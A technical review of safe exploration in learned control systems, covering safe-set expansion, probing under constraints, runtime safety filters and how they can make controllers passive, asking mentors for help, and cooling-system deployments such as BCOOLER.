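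Their first theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the plant stays within its limits at all times and that exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds. By then the controller can use essentially every policy that is safe with a small margin and reachable through other safe policies. The theorem assumes bounded noise, a smooth plant response with a known limit on its complexity, and enough regularity for uncertainty to shrink as data accumulate. The controller must also start in a safe set where it can remain indefinitely and move between any two states within a fixed time.

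A task may need only part of the safe region, so a second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring once the best reward that any plausible model allows is close to the reward that the controller can already guarantee. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal over a finite planning horizon if the controller starts with an accurate model of the dynamics inside the initial safe set.

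In simulations of a drone and a racing car, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored fully before starting the task. It computed each control sequence for the car in about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use. The formal bound on exploration time is much less practical because it can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

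### Learning only from safe behaviour

A more restrictive method learns only from data collected by a policy that already stays within the safe set. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) calls this the behaviour policy. It need not perform well, but it must vary its actions enough to provide useful data.

Let π_b(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) the learned value of that action. After training, the new policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

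π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where λ sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one. (Lim and colleagues first mix a small amount of uniform randomness into π_b so that no probability is exactly zero.) Suppose that λ is 1 and the behaviour policy closes a valve 99 per cent of the time and opens it 1 per cent of the time. Opening the valve must then have a value at least 4.6 higher than closing it before the new policy opens it half the time. If the behaviour policy is passive, the learned policy will tend to be passive too.

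Lim and colleagues prove that the learning equation has a unique solution, but they assume that the behaviour policy is safe. In a small grid world and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the new policies generally did better than the ones that produced the data. But when actions were continuous and the learner had to estimate the behaviour policy from a dataset, the pole-balancing policy was overly conservative and performed poorly.

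### Probing inside predictive control

Model predictive control is a natural place to combine probing with constraints. At each step, the controller plans its inputs over a short horizon, subject to the plant's limits, applies the first input and then plans again. A designer can add a constraint that requires some minimum variation. For the integrator with unknown gain, this could be

u(t)² + u(t−1)² + … + u(t−M+1)² ≥ α

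For several unknown parameters, the corresponding constraint is the lower limit from persistent excitation, applied to a window of past and planned signals.

Suppose the gain and the noise variance are both 1, M is 50 and α is 100. Ordinary regulation contributes about 50 to the sum. The planner can supply the other 50 by adding 5 to one input and subtracting 5 from the next. This moves the output by 5 for one step and adds about 25 to the total squared error, half of what noise adds over the same 50 steps. If the output must stay below 30 and is close to that limit, the planner can subtract first and then add.

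The excitation requirement makes planning harder. An input can meet a minimum size by being large and positive or large and negative, so the acceptable inputs form two separate ranges, and a numerical optimiser may find only the worse one. The requirement may also conflict with the plant's limits and leave no acceptable plan, in which case the controller should relax it. SageDynX has a similar rule, although it requires the controller to visit an uncertain state instead of varying the input by a minimum amount. Its planner is allowed to miss this requirement at a large penalty, and if it finds no informative plan from the current state, the controller returns to the safe set and looks for one from there.

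*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-gatekeeper, a method that decides separately whether to run each experiment. It generates several informative trajectories of different lengths, each followed by a switch to a backup plan. It accepts a trajectory only if the whole sequence passes a safety check and its predicted extra cost fits within the remaining exploration budget. It then chooses the accepted trajectory with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, after a discount for length. If it accepts none, the controller follows a verified plan that does not explore.

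The integrator shows how such a check works. Suppose the gain is between 0.5 and 2, noise never moves the output by more than 3 in one step, and the output must stay between −30 and 30. From an output of 0, an input of 10 can raise the output to 23 at most. Because the gain is constant, an input of −10 would then cancel the effect of the first input and leave only noise, with the output between −6 and 6. From there, an input of minus half the output at each step would keep the output between −12 and 12. The experiment is therefore safe, and the controller can keep the output within its limits afterwards. If the output rises to 10 after the first input, the gain must be between 0.7 and 1.3, and the controller can safely use larger inputs next time.

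The check fails if the gain could be positive or negative. An input of −10 would still undo the experiment, but no fixed feedback gain could serve as a backup. This method therefore cannot guarantee safety for the original dual control problem, in which the controller may not know the sign of the gain.

Naveed and colleagues prove that Dual-gatekeeper keeps the plant within its limits and keeps the total predicted cost of exploration within budget. The proof assumes that disturbances have a known bound, that sensors measure the full state exactly, and that the unknown parameters are constant and start within a known range. A feasible backup must also exist at every planning time. The budget applies only to predicted costs, so actual costs may exceed it.

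They simulated a quadrotor with unknown aerodynamic drag and a racing car with unknown tyre friction. The car's results show how costly caution can be:

| Method | Lap time in seconds | Seconds of deliberate exploration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 244.9 | 0 |
| Learning from normal driving | 77.1 | 0 |
| Weighted exploration bonus | 77.9 | 71.0 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 76.4 | 10.5 |

Without learning, the car had to allow for the whole initial range of friction and took more than three times as long. Learning from normal driving removed almost all of this delay, and deliberate exploration saved only another 0.7 seconds. Dual-gatekeeper shortened the quadrotor's arrival times by 1 to 8 per cent compared with learning from normal flight. Racing and flying already involve plenty of variation, so these experiments don't show how much the method would help a controller in a steady environment.

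The car also had a weaker safety guarantee than the quadrotor, because its backup plans were not safe by construction. The planner simulated each candidate 1,000 times with random friction and disturbances, and accepted it if the estimated failure probability was below a chosen tolerance. This guarantee covers one planning decision, not a whole lap, and depends on the assumed friction distribution.

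In a test where the true friction was at the bottom of the initial range, the car stayed within its limits for eight seconds with a failure tolerance of 1 per cent. With tolerances of 5 and 10 per cent, it broke a limit on tyre force. The manoeuvre accepted at 5 per cent had failed in only 22 of 1,000 simulations. Failures were probably more common at low friction, so a small average failure probability gave little protection to a car on a slippery road.

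### Exploring again after the plant changes

None of the five published algorithms in the table below has a guarantee for a plant that changes during operation. Only some of them would continue to explore.

| Method | What happens to exploration | Risk after the plant changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COX-Q | Continues as long as the policy stays random and costs are within budget | Old data may make cost estimates too low |
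| SOOPER | Fades as the model becomes more certain | The model may be confident and wrong, so the backup takes over too late |
| SageDynX | Ends when more exploration could add little reward | The controller has no rule for starting again |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | Ends with data collection | The behaviour policy may no longer be safe |
| Minimum excitation constraint | Continues in every window | Safety checks may rely on an outdated model |
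| Dual-gatekeeper | Costly experiments end when the budget runs out | The plausible range may exclude the true parameters |

A minimum excitation constraint is the only approach in the table that requires new variation no matter how certain the model is. This variation permanently reduces performance.

Dual-gatekeeper's problem arises because it permanently discards every parameter value that does not fit the data. In the integrator example, it has narrowed the gain's range to between 0.7 and 1.3. If wear then reduces the gain to 0.5, the true value is outside the range. During quiet operation, with inputs of about 1 and noise of up to 3, almost every reading still fits a gain of 0.7. A large input might reveal the error by producing a reading that fits no gain in the range, but the controller may not use a large input until an emergency.

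The designer can allow for change by treating data as less certain as it ages, but this shrinks the safe set. Suppose the pressure at any valve opening may rise by 0.1 bar a day. After the four tests, the controller leaves the valve at 0 and takes readings only there. The largest opening it can show to be safe falls from 6.75 to 6.25 after 10 days, to 5 after 25 days and to 2.75 after 45 days, when it has lost everything it gained from exploring. If an emergency then requires an opening of 6, the controller has to repeat the tests one by one or risk breaking the constraint.

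Repeating the test at 6.25 at least every 10 days would prevent this, if the readings still leave enough room below the limit. In a changing plant, the controller therefore has to keep testing so that it is still allowed to take actions it may need. The schedule depends on the assumed rate of drift, and a long quiet period gives little evidence that this rate is right.

### Safe regions without a safe route

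A controller may never reach some safe actions, however many tests it runs. Suppose the valve's pressure peaks at 12 bar at an opening of 8 and falls to 5 bar at an opening of 12. The larger opening is safe and might be the best one for the task. But the controller's tests stop near 7, and readings at openings below the peak can't show that the pressure falls beyond it.

Prajapat and colleagues restrict their theorem to policies that connect to the initial safe policies through a continuous path of safe policies. They argue that no algorithm that runs only safe policies can be guaranteed to find safe policies outside this connected region. More data from inside the region would not help, but knowledge from other sources might. For a controller that operates a valve, engineers could calculate the pressure from a physical model or test an identical valve where excess pressure does no harm.

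### Traps and irreversible mistakes

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Formally, every state must be reachable from every other state under some policy. A burnt-out motor violates this assumption, because no later action by the controller can repair it.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied learners that do not assume recovery is possible. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. This standard is weaker than low regret because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible there.

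Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning, forever, to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event within a set number of steps, with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to destroy itself. They call this loss incapacitation, because most capable agents in the real world could destroy themselves if they tried.

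The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximum reward forever. In the proof, an agent stops trying a plan after a limited number of attempts. There is another possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever, so the agent would not be optimal there. To be optimal in every possible environment, it must try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

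A second theorem gives a similar result for agents that perform optimally only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible for a fixed share of the time.

These theorems are consistent with the guarantees for safe-set expansion. The valve controller rules out many environments in advance, including any in which the pressure jumps by 20 bar between neighbouring openings. It also gives up the chance of finding a better setting beyond the pressure peak. To avoid a trap that it could otherwise keep entering, a controller needs prior knowledge, a limit on what it will try, or both.

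An agent that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of exploring may stop on its own. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though that time may never come. The agent discounts future reward by 10 per cent per step. At the start, the second action has a 25 per cent chance of already giving 1, and trying it once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 per cent. Another trial would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, which is rational given its beliefs and how heavily it discounts the future, even though the action might start giving rewards later.

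### Asking for help

A learner can avoid some dangerous experiments by asking someone who knows the plant. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor choose its next actions when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent gives little weight to the very distant future. The mentor need not be an expert but must avoid the disasters the designer is worried about.

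A mentor who can only veto the agent's choices may approve a dangerous one. An experienced operator may never have used some complicated and dangerous sequence of commands, and might not recognise the danger if a controller proposed it. Mentee avoids this problem by leaving all exploratory actions to the mentor.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. This is the product of the probabilities for the individual rounds, so a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round gives only a 37 per cent chance over 1,000 rounds. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

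The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary online problem, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn reward in environments with irreversible changes. Under standard assumptions from online learning, its algorithm's average regret approaches zero, and it asks for help in a shrinking share of steps. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

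This rule suits a plant where staff are available but should not have to answer constant questions. In a steady environment, however, a controller may meet nothing unfamiliar for months. In the earlier example, the actuator that had lost half its range behaved normally until the emergency, so a controller that asks only when something looks unfamiliar would have had no reason to ask before then. Once the emergency began, an operator would have had only a few steps to answer.

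## What does a runtime override do, and can it make passivity worse?

A runtime override is a separate mechanism that replaces or alters a learned controller's action when a safety condition requires it. Engineers add one because many learning methods guarantee little on their own. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists no intrinsic closed-loop guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant. An override can provide the guarantee regardless of what the policy has learned. But it also determines which actions reach the plant, and therefore which data the controller can learn from.

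### Four designs

An example with invented numbers shows how the main designs differ. A cart is 4 metres along a track, moving at 3 metres per second towards a wall at the 10-metre mark, and it can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The controller decides once a second and now proposes to coast. After a second of coasting, the cart would need 4.5 metres to stop but have only 3, so every design has to intervene.

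The Simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a trusted backup controller and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to decide when to switch. An explicit override compares the predicted state with a safe set that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit override simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller's actions. For a simulated pendulum, the paper's implicit override checks up to 100 steps of backup control and switches to the backup if any step would break the safety limit.

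Shields are for plants with a finite list of actions. The designer first simplifies the plant to a finite number of states and marks those that count as failures. In each state, the designer forbids any action that might lead to a marked state, then marks any state in which every action is forbidden. The designer repeats these two steps until nothing changes. During operation, the shield removes the forbidden actions from the controller's choices.

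A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where the designer chooses α. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. For the cart, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking, which is now 1.5 metres.

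A predictive filter works like model predictive control, but its plan has to start with an action as close as possible to the proposed one and end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one.

| Design | Action instead of coasting | What the designer must provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex | Full braking, at 1 m/s² | A backup and a test of whether it can still recover |
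| Shield, with a choice of accelerating, coasting or full braking | Full braking, at 1 m/s² | A finite model of the plant |
| Barrier filter with α = 1 | Braking at 0.5 m/s² | A barrier function and a value for α |
| Predictive filter | Braking at 0.46 m/s² | A model for planning and a safe final state |

Simplex leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A barrier filter usually starts earlier and changes less.

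### A probe near a limit

The effect on learning is easiest to see in a plant with no momentum, dx/dt = u, where x must not exceed 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 1, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 1 − x

Suppose x is 0.9 and the controller adds a probing signal that alternates between +0.2 and −0.2. The filter allows at most +0.1, so the plant receives +0.1 and −0.2. The signal's average shifts from zero to −0.05, which pushes the plant away from its limit.

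If the signal alternates quickly, x falls towards 0.8, where the filter no longer changes anything. The controller then gets useful data at 0.8 but none from between 0.8 and the limit. A larger probe moves x further from the limit. Feedback towards a set-point reduces this retreat but does not remove it. With a feedback gain of 1 and a set-point of 0.9, x settles at an average of 0.85.

The filter also makes the data less informative. At 0.9, the average squared input falls by 38 per cent, from 0.04 to 0.025. Worse, an estimator that records the proposed inputs instead of the applied ones will estimate the plant's gain as 0.75 when it is 1. Recording the applied inputs fixes this, but that signal has to be connected to the estimator.

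Much of this loss comes from the choice of α. With α = 2, the filter allows +0.2 at 0.9, so the probe passes unchanged. If the controller updates every 0.1 units of time, any α up to 10 keeps this plant within its limit, so α = 1 is very cautious. A Simplex override would also let the probe through, because the plant can stop at once and so can always recover.

Uncertainty about the plant makes a filter stricter. If the gain could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the filter must allow for a gain of 2, and the largest upward input at 0.9 falls to 0.05. If old data expire and the upper bound rises to 4, it falls to 0.025. This is the turn-off loop again, except that the filter now shrinks the inputs, so an exploration bonus in the controller's objective cannot stop it. The controller in this example can still escape the loop by learning the gain from downward inputs, but that would not help if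 it needed to learn something that only upward inputs near the limit can reveal, such as whether a valve sticks there.

### Resting points that nobody intended

An override can also bring a plant to a complete stop. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated this with a plant that moves in a plane, again with dx/dt = u. Its target is the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce

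V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂²

while a barrier condition keeps the plant out of the circle. When the plant is directly above the obstacle, the way down is blocked. It could go around, but V penalises sideways deviations six times as heavily as vertical ones. V is about 10.1 at the top of the circle and would have to rise to about 12.2 on the way round. The plant therefore stops at the top and comes back after any small disturbance. In their simulation, even a plant that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reached the origin.

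The controller is passive here even though its model is perfect, leaving no uncertainty, and the task doesn't require it to stop. Waiting does not help, because the deviation stays constant instead of growing until the controller has to act. Small probes don't help either, because the plant returns to the same point. A probe would have to move the plant about 1.4 units sideways before it could slide down the other side.

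Retuning the barrier does not remove such points. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter which only corrects a stabilising controller creates unwanted resting points only at the edge of the safe set, and that their location does not depend on α or on the barrier function used for that set. For plants that move in a plane around a bounded obstacle, the paper shows that the number of these points is odd with suitable tuning, so there is at least one. A single point is a saddle, which almost every path avoids, but if there are three, as in the example above, one can be a trap. The paper also gives an obstacle shape that traps the plant under every stabilising controller.

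A single straight limit on a linear plant can cause a different problem, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives exact conditions for this case. A plant with one input has an unwanted resting point if an input that first moves the limited quantity one way eventually moves it the other way. The water level in a boiler can respond like this, because cold feedwater first collapses steam bubbles and lowers the level, then raises it. Close to the upper limit, a filter that uses only the immediate response would add more water. The resting point is unstable in such plants, and by the same theory some trajectories grow without bound. The plant dx/dt = u with x below 1 has neither problem, provided its target is inside the limit.

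Some methods can keep the plant from getting stuck at the obstacle. Reis and colleagues rotate V as the plant approaches, so that the controller's preferred direction never points straight at the circle. They prove that this removes the resting points at the edge for convex barrier functions and plants with enough independent inputs, and every path in their simulations reached the origin. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains the controller with the filter in place. Before training, paths from one side of a circular obstacle ended at a stable resting point. After training, all paths reached the target.

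### Learning behind a filter

A filter can also stall training. At x = 0.9, the filter turns every proposed input above 0.1 into 0.1, so proposals of 0.2 and 5 have the same result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Suppose the best input is −0.05 and the policy proposes 0.5. A slightly smaller proposal would still become 0.1, so a learner that follows the slope of the estimated value sees a slope of zero and keeps proposing 0.5, and the plant keeps receiving 0.1.

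Random variation can free the policy only if there is enough of it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about one proposal in 44 falls below 0.1 and gives the learner new information, but with a standard deviation of 0.04, almost none do. A policy that has become less random during a long steady period is therefore more likely to get stuck behind its filter.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and applied actions, which restores the slope. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with this penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none, and a later study that confirmed this on a real quadrotor. But the penalty also rewards a randomised policy for staying away from the limit. If the policy's average proposal is exactly at the limit of 0.1, half of its proposals incur a penalty.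 Moving the average back by one standard deviation lowers the expected penalty by 85 per cent, so the penalty does not encourage the policy to collect data near the limit. Reducing the randomness also lowers the expected penalty.

A policy may also come to depend on its override. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on a pendulum and two simulated spacecraft docking tasks, and tested them with and without the override. The table shows agents trained with PPO and an implicit Simplex override.

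| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with override | Success without override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the override varied between training runs that differed only in random seed, and was less likely when interventions carried a penalty. Among the types of override, explicit Simplex gave the best results overall. Barrier filters led agents to their first successes sooner, but the agents needed more data to reach a high reward. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the filters' early corrections, which restrict exploration and produce more duplicate data. The clipped probe has the same effect. The most consistent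 method used no override in training, only a penalty for breaking the limits, which is acceptable in a simulator but often not on a real plant.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that the best policy a learner can find behind a perfect safety filter performs as well as the best safe policy, provided it runs through the same filter. The paper disputes the common view that filters limit what a policy can achieve. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest set of states in which some controller can keep it safe forever. It therefore leaves available everything the best safe policy would do. To the learner, the plant and filter together are another environment, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one.

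The proof assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and never changes;
- training always starts in the safe set;
- the plant and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned backup controller, and accepted the action if the car could then stop. The learner using this filter had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. It also learned faster on the circle task, probably because it lost no time to crashes. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods had.

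Overrides helped in other simulations too. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both an input and how long to hold it before the next update. On three plants, policies trained with the override held their inputs 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as policies trained without it, and controlled the plant better. The override had apparently made it safe to learn longer holds. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, added a barrier filter to already trained policies for a simulated aquatic drone. For a policy trained with PPO, collisions fell from 11 per cent to zero and success rose from 84 to 87 per cent, though success varied between runs by more than those three points. Success rose by 7 and 10 percentage points for two policies whose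 training had already discouraged collisions.

Oh and Hamilton disagree less than they seem to. Hamilton and colleagues count a policy's dependence on its override as a failure, whereas Oh and colleagues intend to keep the filter permanently. If the filter stays in place and works, depending on it does no harm. A filter that blocks +0.2 at 0.9 is far from perfect, so the clipped probe doesn't contradict the theorem.

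The assumption that the plant never changes is a bigger problem in a steady environment. A filter that was perfect for a new plant may be too strict or too lax for a worn one. Recomputing the safe set requires data that the filter and the steady conditions have kept out of the records. A good filter need not make a policy passive during training, but this result may not hold once the filter is out of date.

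### Overrides that force a controller to act

The same kind of mechanism can work in the other direction and intervene when the controller does too little. The simplest version enforces a minimum input size. In the earlier example of turn-off, the cautious input of 0.099 was too small to offset the drift. If the estimated gain stays at 0.1, the variance settles at a level that depends on the minimum input:

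| Minimum input | Variance after a long time |
| --- | --- |
| None | Keeps growing |
| 0.1 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

The first row assumes that the deviation stays at 1. A minimum of 0.5 ends the growth and raises the expected squared error of the first step only slightly, from 1.99 to 2.15. Ritschel points out that this rule does not prevent turn-off. The cautious law still shrinks its input, and the rule adds a disturbance when that happens.

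Another rule limits the uncertainty. In one version from Ritschel, if the estimate is fairly good (P ≤ b̂²), the variance after the next step may be at most γb̂². Otherwise the variance must fall to a fraction α of its present value (this α is unrelated to the barrier filter's). Unlike a fixed minimum input, this rule does not override a controller whose uncertainty is already low.

The rule can require large inputs, however. With α = 1/2 and unit noise, the controller needs an input of at least 1/√P to halve the variance P, ignoring drift. That is 1 when P is 1. If the estimated gain stays at 0.1, the rule requires further halvings until P is below 0.01. This takes seven steps, and the last one needs an input of 8. If the true gain were 2, that input would move the output by 16. The rule requires a more precise estimate when the estimated gain is smaller, so it also needs a limit on the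 input.

A supervisor can do better by scheduling separate tests. It tracks the model's uncertainty and requests a test when that uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the integrator's model has a separate gain for commands above 5, which ordinary regulation never uses. After a test, the variance of this gain is 0.01, and possible wear adds 0.0005 a day. If the threshold is 0.04, the supervisor requests the next test after 60 days. With unit noise, one command of about 8.7 brings the variance back to 0.01.

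This supervisor can act without a visible symptom, whereas the alarm in PIECE-CD goes off after control has become worse. But like the schedule for retesting the valve, the supervisor depends on the assumed rate of wear.

It also matters whether the test signal enters before or after the safety filter. The filter may cut down a signal that passes through it, as it did with the probe at 0.9. If the signal enters after the filter, nothing prevents it from breaking a limit. It is safer to send tests through the filter and run them where the filter will not alter them. The probe of ±0.2 needs x to stay below 0.8, so the supervisor could lower the set-point to 0.7 first. Testing behaviour close to the limit requires a less restrictive filter or a different machine.

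### When to hold back a test

The supervisor should delay a test, even one that is due, while a disturbance is in progress, while the backup is out of service, or when the output is so close to a limit that the test could push it past that limit under some plausible model of the plant. It should also wait if something else, such as a change of load, would make the result impossible to interpret.

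The command of 8.7 shows how to check the third condition. When the test is due, the standard deviation of the gain is 0.2. If the estimated gain is 1, the supervisor might allow for a gain of up to 1.6, which is three standard deviations above the estimate. The command could then move the output by about 14, and noise could add about 3. With a limit of 30, the output must start below 13.

A sudden push of 15, like the one in the earlier emergency, could still take the output from zero to 32 if it arrived during the test. Two commands of 6.1 in opposite directions provide the same information and leave enough room, with a worst case of about 28. If emergencies only ever push the output upwards, a downward test is safer still. (None of these commands would reveal an actuator that can no longer go beyond 10. That needs a larger test and a correspondingly stricter check.)

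A test may also not be worth running. Naveed and colleagues criticise weighted exploration bonuses because they can keep rewarding experiments after the information gained has stopped improving performance. Dual-gatekeeper limits such experiments with an exploration budget.

Holding back tests can restore the passivity that the tests were meant to correct. A plant that always runs close to its limit, or always has some minor alarm active, will never meet the conditions for a test. Each refusal may be sensible, but after a year of them the controller has no recent evidence about its large commands. A supervisor therefore needs a deadline for testing as well as a list of reasons to wait. When the deadline passes, it could ask operators to create suitable conditions. Until they do, the controller should stop relying on commands that it has not tested, for example by keeping further from its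 limits.

### The backup that has never run

Simplex is only as good as its backup, and a successful learned controller may never trigger that backup. In the cart example, full braking at 5.5 metres and 3 metres per second stops the cart exactly at the wall, so this is the last moment a Simplex override can switch. If worn brakes can manage only 0.8 metres per second squared, the cart needs 5.6 metres to stop and hits the wall. If the learned controller always braked gently, its records would not reveal this fault, and the override would still calculate that the cart could stop in time.

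The design in Haroon and colleagues similarly depends on its actuator. The backup is a linear feedback that updates at the shortest available interval. The override switches to the backup when the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, set just below the limit at which the backup would need more force than the actuator has. For the pendulum, the threshold is 1.9 degrees below this limit. Since the limit is proportional to the available force, a modest loss of force could lower it to the threshold.

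Haroon and colleagues' largest example is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which the learned policy flew without a single intervention in the evaluation. The condition used to prove that the backup stabilises the plant does not hold for the quadrotor at the chosen interval, and they kept the example to see how far the method works without the proof. The backup might still work, but an intervention rate of zero is no evidence that it would. That rate could result from an excellent policy or from a threshold that is too lax.

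The supervisor can also test the backup by briefly handing over to it while there is plenty of room, and comparing the plant's response with the one the override relies on. For the cart, a second of full braking from 3 metres per second on an open stretch of track should reduce the speed to 2. A reading of 2.2 would reveal the worn brakes, and the override could then switch earlier.

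## What do real installations do, and how is passivity noticed?

Engineers who run learned controllers on real plants usually allow little exploration and keep a conventional controller ready to take over. Few have measured passivity directly. The best-documented case is from cooling large buildings, where months of steady operation produced data that did not show the effects of the controller's actions.

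### Two buildings with learned cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of a learned controller, BCOOLER, on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER ran the plant that chills water to cool the buildings. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps in use. Each trial lasted three months, and BCOOLER alternated daily with the building's rule-based controller. After adjusting for outside temperature and cooling load, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9 per cent on the campus and 13 per cent in the commercial building.

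They had started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. Its rules were deterministic, and many settings had the same value throughout. Neural networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but often ignored the settings and relied only on the state of the plant. Such a model is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use whatever settings the controller chooses.

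Prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the team changed one setting in the model's input, for example from two chillers to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. Restricting the inputs to the most relevant measurements helped, even though it sometimes raised the prediction error. The models still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team fixed this by training only on data from BCOOLER, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

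BCOOLER's data were more varied partly because it explored on purpose. At each step it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It used ten neural networks to predict whether each combination would break a constraint, and discarded those predicted to do so after allowing for disagreement between the networks. In 95 per cent of steps it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 per cent, or about 14 times a day, it picked at random from the promising combinations, favouring those with more uncertain predictions.

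The rule-based controller ran by default, and BCOOLER could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable action. Either company involved could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and only an operator could switch it on again.

Some constraints were too strict. They sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, the rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take. The team found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions and then relaxed the constraints.

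These trials therefore showed two forms of passivity. The old controller produced uninformative data, and the new one was restrained too much. Exploration probably helped with the first problem, but nobody knows how much, because Luo and colleagues did not test the controller without it. Changes in weather and equipment would have made such a test take too long. BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial, which could be due to better data, software fixes or cooler weather.

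### Data centres

The building trials grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres. In 2016 Evans and Gao reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling there by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe the system's algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's.

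Passivity is a greater risk in such a data centre than in an office or a shop, because cooling demand varies less on its own. Luo and colleagues point out that demand in Google's data centres is fairly stable, while demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside.

More recent installations report savings but provide little evidence about exploration. In 2025 Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. They used offline reinforcement learning, so the policy could learn the effects only of actions that varied in the stored records. Passivity therefore remains a risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

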